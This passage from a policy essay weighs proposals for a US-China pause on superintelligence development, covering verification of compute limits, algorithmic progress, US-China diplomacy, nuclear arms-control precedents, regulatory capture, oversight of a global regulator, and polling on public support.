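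The paper's result therefore fits a short delay for safety work much better than a decades-long moratorium. It also assumes that there are only two states, each chooses once, and the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect extra competitors to make a pause harder to sustain. They also point out that a government does not make decisions as a single person would. An American president thinks about the next election, and a Chinese leader who signed a treaty would have to trust future American presidents.

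What matters in the model is how large governments believe *C* and *W* to be. Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, citing expert statements, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. But signing a declaration costs a government almost nothing. President Trump seems to believe that *W* is close to 1. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

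### What inspectors can see

Large amounts of hardware are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes use. A data centre of that size needs its own substation and can be photographed by satellite.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access, and later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips. Inference-only chips would make this easier. Scher and colleagues would also let the United States and China each gather their own evidence, so neither had to trust the other's inspectors or a neutral agency.

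Small-scale training is very hard to detect. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement allows outside monitored buildings, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Somebody with a few chips can also start from a model that others have trained, and no treaty could recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

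The draft agreement relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor research, which is even harder to inspect. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, gives some idea of how well that might work. The Soviet Union joined the ban and secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility in 1979, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A country whose researchers can travel and talk freely would probably find it harder to keep such a secret, so this kind of verification works worst in countries that restrict their researchers, where it is most needed.

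In the simpler model, verification only has to make each side confident enough to abstain. Counting chips could plausibly do that as long as a dangerous training run needs a very large number of them.

### How quickly a compute limit wears out

A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit after five years would match one that used 243 times as much compute with the original algorithms. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would match one that used about 7,800 times as much.

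Estimates of the true rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 1.8- to 5.3-fold improvement a year, with a central figure close to the threefold rate Scher and colleagues cite. The paper's data stop in 2023, before AI agents did much of the research, so the rate could now be higher.

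Governments would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improved to stop a run at the limit from becoming more powerful. The table starts from the draft agreement's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its last column shows how long a single H100 running at half speed would take to reach the lowered limit.

| Improvement each year | Value of a run at a fixed limit after five years | Limit needed to cancel this out | Time on one H100 |
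|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 20 times today's | 5 × 10^22 | 19 months |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4 × 10^21 | 48 days |
| 5.3 times | About 4,100 times | 2 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| 6 times | About 7,800 times | 1 × 10^20 | 36 hours |

Except in the top row, governments would end up policing what one person could do with one chip in a few days or weeks. If they left the limit unchanged, developers could eventually legally train models as capable as today's best. Suppose training GPT-6 Astra took five months on 100,000 chips like the H100, or about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP could match it after six and a half years at the threefold rate, or four years at the sixfold rate.

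These figures probably overstate the problem for a strict moratorium, because researchers need compute to discover better methods. ChinaTalk reports that Anson Ho, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find such improvements faster. Some improvements may also help only very large runs. If restrictions on chips and research together cut the rate of improvement to 1.3 times a year, a run at the compute limit would be less than four times as effective after five years. A compute limit on its own can work for a few years, but a longer halt depends on people also stopping research, which inspectors can barely check.

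### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they could not agree on a name for the dialogue, so Washington says it is about "Super Intelligence" and Beijing says it is about AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

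Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Frudd reports that Trump said afterwards both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

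Meanwhile, the rivalry has intensified. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the summit produced no major breakthrough. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry had already rejected Dario Amodei's call to curb Chinese AI in September.

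The talks might still bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together if both shared test results and reported incidents honestly. A moratorium is possible only if both estimates are above the threshold. But each government has a reason to exaggerate the danger to get the other to slow down, so shared experiments would be more convincing than shared reports.

How long the United States could pause alone depends on its lead over China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* similarly puts that model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

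Chinese AI companies progress quickly partly because they follow American ones. American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute, which by one estimate should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models (distillation). They also save money by waiting until training data get cheaper. If American companies paused, Chinese ones could still approach the existing frontier by copying, but they would have nobody to copy beyond it. The United States would therefore probably keep its lead through a pause of several months, but would probably lose it during a pause of several years that China didn't join.

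A large lead makes the leader willing to pause in the game-theory model. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that this works in practice, because nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, such as China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's but matters little while China is short of advanced chips. She also cites research showing that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If she is right, widening the lead will not produce a pause unless the government says in advance how large a lead it needs.

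An agreement between the two countries would not be enough forever. Scher and colleagues estimate that if nobody enforced it elsewhere, the next closest developer would reach today's frontier within a couple of years.

### What nuclear arms control can teach

According to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Those treaties show that enemies can limit their most powerful weapons without trusting each other. They worked best when they limited things each side could count for itself. The 1972 arms agreement, for example, limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, but did not limit the number of warheads.

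The 1963 test ban is a less encouraging precedent. It prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Both then moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A compute limit could similarly push AI developers towards small experiments and better algorithms.

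The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in several ways. During the Cold War, a country that hid 50 extra warheads gained little, because its enemy already had thousands. A country that secretly built a superintelligence might win outright, so an AI treaty has to catch violations that a nuclear treaty could miss without much harm. People can also copy a stolen model in minutes. Weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, while businesses everywhere want AI chips.

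Restraint should be easier to agree on for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as its rival, while nuclear weapons under a government's control mainly threaten other people. Roussel and colleagues treat this as a central difference. It gives both sides a selfish reason for restraint that they never had with nuclear weapons, but only if both believe they might lose control. The new incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which made accidents less dangerous but did not reduce either country's arsenal.

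### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Many critics accuse the AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump adviser, says in Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) that the companies' motives are not purely altruistic, since they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called Amodei's September essay a sales pitch for Anthropic's shares.

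UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an article in Chinese, describes another financial motive. The journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit the companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. In the same article, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing loudly and publicly about AI regulation, and most of them distrust the industry. He adds that businesses lose influence over an issue as it becomes politically important.

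Tabarrok's reply is reassuring about the passage of a law but much less so about the years afterwards, when the public has lost interest and specialists fill in the details. Amodei would let a regulator decide which companies count as frontier developers, so the most valuable details would be settled at that later stage. We can learn little about whether a rule is good from the motives of the people who propose it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who opposes a slowdown, has a financial interest too, because he earns money from every new data centre.

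One useful check is how a particular rule would affect a newcomer. Suppose an outside audit costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but all of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million. A company that trains frontier models already spends far more than that on chips, so rules that apply only at the frontier should keep out few competitors. The risk of keeping out competitors grows if governments have to lower a compute limit every year to keep up with better methods, because a rule that at first covered five giant companies would gradually cover everybody.

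A freeze could protect the leading companies more than licensing would. Under the draft agreement, a company that had already trained a model above the limit could keep selling it, while newcomers could not legally train a similar one. Governments could respond by capping prices, taxing the extra profit, or requiring the company to license its model to competitors. Advocates of a ban rarely discuss these measures, although they would address one of the most common objections to their proposals.

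Competition law may treat companies that privately agree to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring the slowdown would avoid this problem and would also bind companies that had refused to join.

### Who would restrain the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

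Parekh reports that Amodei's plan calls for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. But Parekh also calls the plan something close to a licence to train, because officials could block a training run even when no harm was imminent. Published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make that power harder to abuse within a democracy.

No court would have authority over a global regulator. Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council led by the United States and China would know where nearly every advanced chip was, approve or refuse training runs, and question researchers. Because each could block the other, neither could easily turn the council against its rival. They could still use it together against everyone else, for example by calling a smaller country's research dangerous to keep that country dependent on their own models.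 Giving other countries seats on the council would reduce this risk but slow its decisions.

Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development also leads towards oppression, because governments could use advanced AI for propaganda, mass surveillance and policing. This is a good reply, because anyone who thinks the winner of the AI race wins everything should expect that winner to have more power than any inspector, with no limits agreed in advance.

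But much depends on what the regulator itself may own. An agency that can only inspect chips and stop training runs has the power to obstruct, which people can resist or repeal, but one that runs the world's only legal superintelligence project would control the technology that the two states had agreed not to race for. The risk of tyranny could therefore be greatest at the end of a moratorium, when governments let such a project begin. They could reduce it by keeping inspectors separate from developers and by agreeing before the ban starts on who would control the finished system, though the draft agreement would give most of the world's people no vote on that.

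### What the public wants

Roussel and colleagues cite an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure includes people who thought that nobody should ever develop it. The institute surveyed 2,000 adults, so the sampling error is only about two points either way.

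The wording is a bigger problem, because few people would say they wanted a dangerous technology before it was safe. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result, but that poll dates from May 2023 and found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Someone can believe that and still oppose a ban, perhaps because they expect China to ignore it.

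In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because the question mentioned a cost, this is better evidence that people would accept some delay, though "more slowly" could mean a few weeks, and data security is popular for reasons that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

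Parekh reports that in the November 2026 elections, candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules for data centres won in states from Texas to Ohio. But voters who live near a data centre may worry more about noise and electricity bills than about extinction, and they voted on many other issues too.

Neither poll can show whether the public would support a moratorium lasting decades. To find out, pollsters would have to say how long the moratorium would last and which medicines it might delay, and ask separately about moratoriums with and without China. They would also have to ask people outside the United States, including in China, where the government limits what people can safely say about its policies.
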